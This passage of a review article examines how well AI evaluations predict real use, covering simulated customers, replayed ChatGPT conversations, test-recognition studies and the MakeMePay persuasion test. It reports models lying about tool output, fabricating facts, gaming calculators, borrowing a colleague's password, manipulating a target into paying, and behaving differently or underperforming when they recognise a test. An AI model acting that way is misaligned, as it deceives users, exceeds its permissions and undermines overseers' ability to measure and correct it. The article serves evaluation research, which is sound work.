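The researchers then built a simulated user from GPT-4o. It wrote an opening message and, after each reply, either asked something else or gave its final answer. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. The table shows how well each method predicted users' accuracy on the test questions that had enough human answers, with errors in percentage points.

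| Method | GPT-4o, correlation | GPT-4o, average error | Llama, correlation | Llama, average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, free answers | 0.49 | 20 | 0.61 | 20 |
| Simulator before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 19 | 0.39 | 23 |
| Simulator after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 15 | 0.65 | 17 |

Before fine-tuning, the simulator made too few human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well users would do. Its correlations were lower than those from asking the model the question directly, so adding a simulated user made the forecast worse. Fine-tuning raised the correlations a little under half the way to about 0.9 and reduced the average error by 21% to 26%. For Llama, however, the final correlation of 0.65 is so close to the 0.61 for the model alone that the difference could be due to chance.

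The test questions were new to the simulator, but the chatbots and the kind of participant were not. A developer would want to use the simulator on a chatbot that nobody has tried yet, and the study doesn't show that this works.

### Customer service with real people

Two studies from 2026 used τ-bench, a popular set of agent tasks in which a simulated customer contacts an airline or a shop and a program checks the database at the end. Both studies had people play the customer, with the same instructions, agent and tasks.

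Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 adults in the United States and covered all 165 tasks three times, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models they tried as customers, with a highest rate of 77.8%.

Zhou and colleagues describe the simulators as an "easy mode". About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o used polite expressions about three times as often. In one task, a participant returning an air purifier identified himself with just a name and postcode and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three. Simulators also put more of the relevant details in their messages and were less likely to accuse the agent when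 it made a mistake.

The true gap may be larger than 14 points. The researchers used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which a participant seemed to have played the role badly. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject confused or careless customers, it removed some of the people hardest to serve.

A simulated user can resemble people in conversation without accurately predicting an agent's success rate with them. Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks into five levels of difficulty and measured how far the agent's success rate with each simulator was from its rate with people. GPT-4o's writing style was among the least human in their main comparison, but its average error was the smallest, at 9.6 points. That was close to the 8.1-point difference between groups of human participants on the same measure. GPT-5.1 reacted to problems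 most like people did, yet its error was 17.2 points. Nobody could have known that GPT-4o had the smallest error without the human data.

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person didn't help much. In a trial on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini was prompted to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its error rose from 18 to 29 points.

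The study also raises doubts about using the program's verdict as the criterion. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, since an agent that correctly refuses a forbidden refund passes the database check without giving the customer what they wanted. But even a simulator that predicted the program's verdict perfectly would be a poor guide to whether participants thought the agent had done its job.

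### Differences between groups of users

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the agent on 18 of the shop tasks and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent never completed with a simulated customer to those it always completed. This selection set the average success rate with simulated customers at 50%. With American participants, the rate was 45.2%.

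The difference is only 5 points because larger errors in both directions partly cancel out. On tasks that the agent had never completed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks that it had completed 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded with 39.0%. The average error across the six levels of simulated success was 15.1 points.

Part of this error may be a statistical artefact, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each. An agent with a 10% chance of completing a task will fail all five runs 59% of the time, which puts the task in the 0% group. Five new runs with the same simulator would also have produced some successes in that group, and some failures among the tasks with a perfect record. Comparing people with new simulated runs would show how much of the 15.1 points is real.

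The artefact can't explain the differences between groups of people, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results. The agent's success rate with simulated users was 50%, almost the same as its 50.6% rate with White speakers of Standard American English. Its rate with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English was 39.4%, so the simulation overestimated it by about 11 points. The difference between the two groups remained after controls for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 points, though only 22 of the Black speakers were in that age group. Among adults under 35 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success rates ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

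A developer who looked only at the simulated score could release an agent that works as expected for one group of customers but fails another much more often. Averaging over all real customers would hide the same problem, so the human check has to report results by group.

The agent's success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that upgraded its simulator and its agent together could mistake that gain of about 9 points for an improvement in the agent.

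Simulated conversations also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but 24.5% of those with people, and the user alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures but 62.2% of those with people. A developer who learned only from simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's execution and too little on handling customers who misread a question or forget half of their request.

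Neither study shows whether simulators rank agents correctly, because people in each study worked with only one agent. Zhou and colleagues still consider simulators valuable for broad comparisons of models. They may be right, but a simulated customer who is easier to serve than a real one could make the worse agent score higher. Suppose one agent asks for missing details and another acts on whatever it has. If the simulated customer supplies every detail at once, the first agent's habit of asking gives it no advantage.

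### Comparing whole sets of conversations

Liu and colleagues developed a framework called realsim to check whether a simulator is representative of real users. They collected about 1,000 real conversations with chatbots in 16 areas, such as travel planning, nutrition and job applications, and summarised what each user was trying to do. Seven simulators then attempted the same tasks. The researchers compared the real and simulated conversations on eight features: length, intent, feedback, emotion, language, personal details, knowledge and errors.

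Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while the six simulators that relied on prompts alone wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulators also revealed more about their supposed lives and gave much more positive feedback. Tailoring the persona to the task often made the simulation less realistic. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 words per conversation with a generic persona and 2,102 with a tailored one.

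The seventh simulator, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages and usually resembled real users more closely than the other six did. On a scale where 0 means an identical mix of feedback and 100 means no overlap, it scored 7, compared with 45 for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the test conversations came from the collection it was trained on, which gave it an advantage. It did not reproduce some differences between areas, such as the greater sadness in requests for songs and poems.

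These results suggest that simulated users make conversations too easy, but realsim doesn't measure how much that changes a chatbot's score. The simulators all talked to GPT-4o-mini, while the real conversations came from older public collections involving other chatbots. Some real users may have complained more because they got worse answers.

Medical conversations are harder to collect. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) therefore compares virtual patients with human actors, and acknowledges that actors are an imperfect standard. *The Complexities of Patient-Centred Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Matos, Buege and colleagues, 2026) instead analyses 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot. The patients varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion, whereas developers often test with cooperative simulated patients. The researchers built a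 patient simulator to address this mismatch. Basing a simulator on real conversations is a sensible way to make it representative, but showing that it predicts how a model performs with real patients requires comparing the model's scores with both.

### A test that people's reactions supported

The most encouraging example is *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025), which counted how often chatbots showed 14 humanlike behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have a body. A simulated user opened each conversation with one of 960 prepared messages, such as a remark about burnout followed by a question about what the chatbot enjoyed as a child. The conversation continued for five turns, and three AI judges labelled the chatbot's replies.

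The researchers then had 1,101 people talk to a chatbot that showed either many of these behaviours or few. The chatbot that showed more of them seemed more human to people, both in what they stated and on indirect measures, so their perceptions agreed with the test.

For most of the behaviours, more than half of the first appearances came after the chatbot's first reply. This doesn't prove that the behaviours build up during a conversation, because one with a constant 10% chance in every reply would first appear after the opening reply in 76% of the five-turn conversations that contained it. But a single-message test would miss these later appearances, so the simulated user was useful even though nobody had shown it to be representative.

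The test probably succeeded because its simulated user didn't need to be very realistic. A chatbot can claim to have had a childhood whether or not the user writes like a real person, but a refund may depend on whether the customer remembers the booking number. The ranking of the broad types of behaviour also stayed the same when a different model or persona played the user.

The human study compared two deliberately different chatbots, so it can't show that the test would correctly rank the four commercial ones, whose results were similar. The prepared messages were also meant to provoke the behaviours, so the test can't measure how often those behaviours occur in ordinary use.

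### When to trust a simulator and when to recheck it

A simulator is most trustworthy for finding failures. If an agent deletes a booking when a simulated customer asks to change it, the developer has found a fault, even if real customers behave differently. To choose between agents, developers need evidence that the agents rank in the same order with simulated users as with real ones. To forecast a success rate, they need evidence that the simulated and real rates match for the relevant tasks and groups of users.

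As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest running every task with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set that covers each area and includes easy and hard tasks. Developers should report whether the ranking and main conclusions stay the same with people. If they use human conversations to improve the simulator, they need different ones to test it. A result that holds across several simulators is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one model, but the simulators may all be too patient.

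A few hundred conversations can be enough for the human check. For a success rate near 64%, about 350 independent conversations give a 95% margin of error of 5 points. Comparing two agents with the same margin takes about 700 conversations with each, or fewer if people attempt the same tasks with both. Checking important groups of users separately requires this many conversations for each group.

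No study here measured how long such a check remains valid, so any fixed interval for repeating it would be a guess. It makes more sense to repeat the check when the simulator model, the kind of task or the group of users changes. The simulator model clearly matters, given the 9-point difference between two versions of Claude. A major update to the agent should also prompt a recheck, because people may respond differently to the new version. If a developer trains the agent against the simulator, real people need to test it after each round of training, since the agent may have learned to satisfy a simulated customer who never forgets anything.

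## Forecasting a model's behaviour by replaying real conversations

Simulated customers and patients tend to make conversations too easy. A developer with a popular chatbot can instead use the millions of messages it already has from real users. It can cut off a past conversation after one of the user's messages and have a new model write the next reply. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to forecast how often new models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave. They then compared the forecasts with the models' replies to ChatGPT users after release.

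### The five steps

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to compare two loans, and then asked what the cheaper one would cost in total. The researchers keep the conversation up to the second question, delete GPT-5.2's answer to it and have GPT-5.4 answer instead. The whole procedure goes as follows:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
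2. Have the new model write the next reply, in software that imitates the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions that an AI grader will follow for each behaviour, and count how many replies it flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, have the same grader follow the same instructions on the new model's replies to real users, and compare the rates.

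The researchers then check whether the audit missed an important new behaviour, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were to the real ones.

### What the forecasts had to beat

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, more than half of them with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the rest are kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool. GPT-5 graded all the replies. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but for earlier releases they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

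The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler ways of forecasting. One was Challenging Prompts, a structured test made up of real prompts to which earlier models responded badly. OpenAI reports the results when it releases a model, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on this test don't represent average traffic, so the researchers had to convert them. For each behaviour, they fitted a line relating three earlier models' test results to those models' real rates, and used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. The test covers only nine of the 20 behaviours, and all nine involve harmful content.

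The other baseline predicted that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. A forecast that can't beat this baseline has no incremental validity, however accurate it looks.

### Predicting the direction of change

The nine behaviours and three releases give 27 cases in which both the simulation and Challenging Prompts could predict whether a rate would rise or fall.

| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
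|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

For large changes, the simulation did much better. Challenging Prompts was right in 7 of the 13 cases, one fewer than if it had always predicted a rise. When the researchers included the behaviours that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation was still right for 84% of the large changes.

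The gap between 92% and 54% comes from only five cases, three of which involve extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts in Challenging Prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, and the researchers counted this as wrong. That is fair, because a test on which every model gets a perfect score gives no warning of problems. In the 10 cases where Challenging Prompts predicted a direction, it was right in 7, compared with 9 for the simulation.

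For small changes, neither method did much better than chance. This matters less, because few decisions depend on whether a rate rises from 11.3 to 11.4 per 100,000.

### Predicting the rate

Across 60 pairs of behaviour and release, the simulation's predicted rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, equivalent to predicting 15 or 6.7 when the real rate is 10.

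Yet for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming no change from GPT-5.2 (*p* = 0.66). The correlation is high mainly because some behaviours are consistently much more common than others. GPT-5.4 concealed uncertainty in 247 of every 100,000 replies and gave unsafe help with self-harm in 4, and the figures for GPT-5.2 were almost the same. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

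The two methods differ on individual behaviours. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly that lies about tools would triple, which a forecast of no change would have missed. But it predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast.

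Which method wins overall depends on how the errors are scored. The researchers had chosen in advance a score that measures how surprising the real count is under each forecast. If a behaviour occurs in *K* of *N* replies and the forecast was *p*, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

and lower is better. For errors of the same proportion, the penalty grows with the real rate, so mistakes about common behaviours count most. The simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse because it was so far off on fabricated facts. Without that one behaviour it would have come out ahead. This isn't a reason to leave the behaviour out, but it does mean that the comparison is close to a tie.

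The simulation beat the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but on only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues reasonably point out that large changes matter most. However, a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, and the no-change forecast is bound to do badly on behaviours chosen because their rates changed.

When the simulation predicted a large change, it got the direction right for three of five behaviours. For each of the five, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was at least twice or at most half GPT-5.2's real rate. The real rates of the other two, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, moved the opposite way. This is a stricter test than the one behind the 92%, for which the researchers compared simulated rates for both models, because comparing two simulations cancels any error that affects both equally. For hate,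 the simulated rate rose from 14 to 25 while the real rate rose from 18 to 39, so the direction was right although both simulated rates were too low.

A developer could try to correct for such errors by simulating the old model first, then scaling the new model's forecast by the factor that would have corrected the old one. Applied to the published figures, this method would have improved the GPT-5.4 forecasts for harassment and hate but worsened those for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing.

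### The narrow win over Challenging Prompts

The simulation's forecasts were better than the Challenging Prompts estimates on 6 of 9 behaviours, and the difference in average score was just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). This result comes from the researchers' second set of forecasts. They registered the first set on 6 March 2026, after GPT-5.4 was ready but before users had it. Those forecasts also had a better average score than Challenging Prompts, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). The researchers then made the replay software more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The *p*-value for the difference was now 0.006, but they later found a mistake in their Challenging Prompts estimates, and correcting it raised the *p*-value to 0.047. They made this correction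 after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmatory.

Updating the software was legitimate because the team hadn't yet seen the outcomes, so it couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to them. But a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts, which didn't clearly beat either baseline.

Challenging Prompts also forecast rates poorly. In the published scores for its nine behaviours, the no-change assumption, which reuses the previous model's rates, was far more accurate than Challenging Prompts and only slightly less accurate than the simulation. One reason is that the researchers had only three earlier models from which to fit each line. For example, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, which the fitted line converted into a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4.

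### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay software differs from the real product, or because people ask the new model different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. Any difference between that replay and the real rate must come from the software or from chance, since the conversations are the same. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

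forecast / real rate = (own replay / real rate) × (forecast / own replay).

Errors in opposite directions can make a forecast look more accurate than the simulation is. Suppose the real rate is 20, replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 10, and replaying GPT-5.2's conversations gives 15. The simulation has halved the rate, but using the older conversations has raised it by half, so the forecast is three-quarters of the real rate.

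The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay software and ChatGPT. If the replays had imitated the product perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the replays generated text through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. That is encouraging, because software is easier to fix than a forecast of what people will ask in the future. They haven't yet published a forecast for a later ChatGPT release that shows how much the fix helps.

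They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the product's instructions may explain some of this. Replaying the most recent conversations might therefore help. The weekly variation also limits the precision of any single forecast.

Sessions in which a model uses tools are harder to replay. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests, and letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' responses. It could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that day, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only network services. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Another model saw a real and a simulated ending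 to the same session and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when GPT-5.4 had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This shows that the imitation is convincing. On rates, the paper reports that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in replays of its own sessions as it had in the originals. It also gives forecasts for GPT-5.5, but not the actual results. OpenAI has since used the method on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That compares two simulated rates, so it can't show whether either matches the rate in real use.

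### Evaluation awareness

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. A model's ability or tendency to recognise a test, called evaluation awareness, can make even an otherwise perfect test a poor predictor of behaviour in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes for tests and 10% of those it takes for real. If it recognises 99% of the scenarios in a test, its measured rate will be 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 1.1%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate in use will be 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10%, or about 9.6%.

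A test can also overstate how badly a model behaves with real users. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, note that a model may behave badly in a test because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. It may also deliberately do poorly on a test of dangerous skills.

Li and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the interaction served a practical purpose. Depending on the model, the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one was 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal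 activity of all six models it examined also differed between test prompts and real ones.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or act on it. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing thoughts about being tested. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to the reasoning of models with public weights and found at most small effects on their answers. The invented figures of 1% and 10% therefore illustrate what could happen, and nobody knows how large the typical difference is.

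Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own behaviour as tests or real conversations. It recognised between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test, which often contained obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. Many of the misclassified real conversations came from people trying out the chatbot or doing homework.

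The researchers also measured how often the model reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored. It did so in 62% to 76% of transcripts from alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, and in 0.12% of real conversations. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

These awareness results come from GPT-5.2 replaying its own conversations. Forecasting is harder because a new model has to continue a conversation that another model began. Li and colleagues found that even replacing the last nine messages didn't remove the traces of the original model, whose family still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like a transcript seemed. In the GPT-5.4 forecast, though, the grader flagged remarks about being tested in 2.7 per 100,000 replayed replies and 2.2 per 100,000 real ones, so the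 traces didn't make the model mention tests much more often. It could still have noticed it was being tested without saying so, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the same kind of comparison for another model, warns that silence isn't evidence of unawareness.

A likely reason the simulation beat Challenging Prompts is that a random sample of conversations represents ordinary use better than a collection of difficult ones does. Lower evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain the result, because Challenging Prompts also come from real conversations, so a model should find them hard to recognise as tests.

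### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't see ChatGPT's traffic, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators collected them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting predictions of the models' behaviour were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and were right 64% of the time.

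In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), two members of the same team, repeated the exercise on five models, adding GPT-5 and the older o3. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates across models and behaviours. For the dishonest behaviours and others like them, the average error was 3.6-fold when the grader could read the model's reasoning and 4.0-fold when it couldn't. The paper gives 2.5-fold and 3.1-fold for the same comparison. The figures differ because they cover different sets of models, so each pair applies only to its own set. In both, outsiders lose some accuracy by not seeing the reasoning, but not much on average.

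Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models separately for each behaviour. Over 18 behaviours, the average rank correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.57. Each ranking is rough because it covers only five models, but the average correlation was clearly better than chance. Replaying WildChat conversations also reproduced GPT-5.1's high rate of calculator hacking, although the models in the original conversations had never done it.

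The method worked far less well for six behaviours that depend on tools or longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work. Their errors were about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviours. This seems inconsistent with an average error of 3.6-fold, because those six are most of the eight behaviours in that average. Sheahan and Carroll may have averaged in different ways, since a few very large errors would dominate an ordinary mean of ratios. The weakness is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used have only one or two messages from the user, and 3% contain only a greeting.

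Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, offer outsiders a method that is closer to work with coding agents. They cut real, public coding sessions partway through and had a language model continue as the user, steering towards a situation in which the agent might overstep its instructions. In one such situation, the agent's password fails and a colleague's is in a nearby file. When a judge compared the continued sessions with a separate set of real ones, it picked the continued sessions as more realistic 42% of the time, almost the same as the 43% for the original sessions.

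These continuations are about as realistic as the OpenAI replays, but they measure how agents behave in situations the researchers set up. The misbehaviour appeared in 1% to 94% of cases, depending mostly on the situation. Researchers can use these figures to compare how likely three agents are to borrow a colleague's password in such situations. To forecast how often this happens in real use, they would also need to know how often such situations arise.

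### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies. They had the models reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, and ranked the models by how often their replies did. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. In Petri, one language model tests another in invented scenarios about matters such as deception or escaping oversight, and a third model scores the result. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

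This shows only that the two tests agree, because nobody compared either ranking with how the 11 models behaved with real users. Both sets of scores improved over time, and any two measures that improve with each generation of models will rank them similarly. Sheahan and Carroll also had to identify some models in the Petri results by their release dates. They cautiously suggest that both tests track general quality, because ordinary faults such as invented facts or clumsy refusals can affect Petri's overall score too. If so, the agreement is little evidence about rare, serious harms.

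Petri is a poor stand-in for real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which 95% of Petri transcripts seemed less realistic than matching transcripts from real use. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that giving Petri's auditor a real codebase to work with sometimes reduced how much misbehaviour the auditor drew out. Petri's scores therefore depend on what the auditor is given to read, so they can't serve as the criterion for another test.

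### How far the results reach

OpenAI was forecasting its own models with data that nobody else can check, and it has an interest in showing that it can foresee problems. The researchers did publish results that count against them. For example, when they corrected a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, their forecast went from slightly better than the no-change forecast to slightly worse. But another company would have to repeat the study on its own traffic to show that the method works elsewhere.

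A more basic problem is that GPT-5 labelled both the simulated and the real replies, so errors shared by the two sets of labels contaminate the criterion. If GPT-5 misses half of the harassment in each set, the forecast will match the measured rate, but the true rate will be twice as high. Shared errors do less damage to a prediction that harassment will rise, as long as GPT-5 misses the same share for both models. OpenAI had checked the graders for earlier safety reports, but human labels on a sample of real conversations would show how large the remaining errors are.

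The traffic also covered only part of real use. It left out business customers, coding tools, programs that call the model directly, chats with attached files, temporary chats, and users who had opted out of having their data used. The real rates came from the same selection, so we can't tell from the match between forecast and outcome what happens in the excluded traffic. People may well choose temporary chats for the subjects where a bad answer would do the most harm.

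Each replay also covers only one reply. The old model wrote the earlier replies, and the user never gets to react to the new one, so a replay reveals little about failures that build up over many messages. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns but found no meaningful improvement. Those turns presumably needed a simulated user, with the weaknesses described in the previous section.

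All the forecasts concern successive models in one series, used in much the same way. When a release lets people do something new, old conversations contain few examples of it. The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has also had little testing. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, and it correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would bring nothing new above about 3 cases per 100,000. But calculator hacking was common and is the only new behaviour it could have found so far.

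Replaying conversations can't reliably detect harms rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has a 90% chance of missing it, but a product with 50 million conversations a day would produce about five cases daily. The researchers suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling. Until someone shows that this works, finding such failures will require scripted scenarios and people who try to break the model.

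## Why validity against real use is rarely checked

OpenAI could check its forecasts because it had the models, the users and the conversations. Most people who write tests have none of these, and few compare their results with real use. The best count of how many do comes from *Measuring what Matters*, a review led by Andrew Bean. His team started with 46,114 conference papers and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, which 29 experts then read.

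Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning someone's question into a working database query. Of the papers, 53.4% gave some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most relevant to real use, 31.2% included a comparison to a more realistic setting.

Even that figure overstates how often papers compared their results with results from more realistic settings. The reviewers recorded whether each paper made such a comparison, for example between answering exam questions and helping doctors in practice. They answered yes for 23 papers, no for 308, and "the benchmark is itself realistic" for 119. The 31.2% seems to combine the 23 and the 119, so only about 5% of the papers made an actual comparison. The rest of the 31.2% relied only on the benchmark's resemblance to real use. The 23 comparisons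 weren't necessarily criterion studies, since a more realistic setting can be another test with no users in it.

These figures are rough. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and its papers end in 2024, before most of the studies described in earlier sections appeared. Researchers may do better now, but there seems to be no newer count. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey from June 2026, still relies on this one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still describes many standard benchmarks as synthetic or highly constrained, though it describes GDPval, a newer benchmark, as a step towards realistic tasks.

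### MakeMePay

MakeMePay is a persuasion test from OpenAI that involves no people. One model plays a con artist, with instructions to manipulate the other party into making a payment. A second model plays the target and is told that it has just received $100 and should use it rationally. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, a 2025 safety report, describes 1,000 conversations in which GPT-4.5 played the con artist and GPT-4o played the target. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of them, the highest rate of any model compared.

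The card's section on persuasion contains no results from people. OpenAI wrote there that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion in the real world, where a message may be personalised or reach someone repeatedly. Readers still took MakeMePay scores as evidence about persuading people. Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models?* described the test as a way to evaluate how well an earlier model could persuade people. Schmalbach's blog post *GPT-4.5* suggested that the model might be "the most effective digital con artist ever created".

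The score depends on how gullible the mark is, which the tester can choose. The version of *Make Me Pay* for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, offers three characters for the mark: one who is careful with money, one who knows the other party will try to deceive them, and one who wants to give the money away as soon as possible. The documentation gives no evidence on whether any of them behaves like the people fraudsters contact.

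In a later study, *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a tutorial meant to help people resist persuasion by AI. Some participants took the place of the model that is asked for money in MakeMePay, and talked with a persuader built on GPT-4o. Of the 34 who hadn't taken the tutorial, 11 (32.4%) agreed to pay. Fan and colleagues compare this with OpenAI's 57% and suggest that tests between models may overestimate how easily AI persuades people.

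The comparison is weak evidence. The 57% was GPT-4.5's score, so the two results differ in both the persuader and the target. The participants knew that no real money would change hands, and they had just answered questions about whether they notice AI influencing them. With 34 people, the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 49%.

Even the direction of the difference between people and the simulated mark depends on the measure. People paid less often, but they may have lost as large a share of their money. Those who paid gave $60.82 on average, so the 34 participants together gave up about 20% of their pretend money. GPT-4o, as the mark, gave up 21% to the most successful model OpenAI compared and less to GPT-4.5.

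A study with one persuader also can't show whether MakeMePay ranks models correctly. Nobody seems to have compared several models' MakeMePay scores with their success at persuading people, and related research gives little reason to expect them to match. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between models and people about which arguments change minds (0.08 to 0.18, again on a scale where 0 is chance). In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), ordinary simulated targets scored 64 for resemblance to people, compared with 80 for a human reference.

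A machine can also be harder to persuade than a person. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 persuaded people using approaches that had failed with a rational bot. One suggested explanation is that people volunteer what they want, so the persuader doesn't have to work it out.

### Private conversations and disputed outcomes

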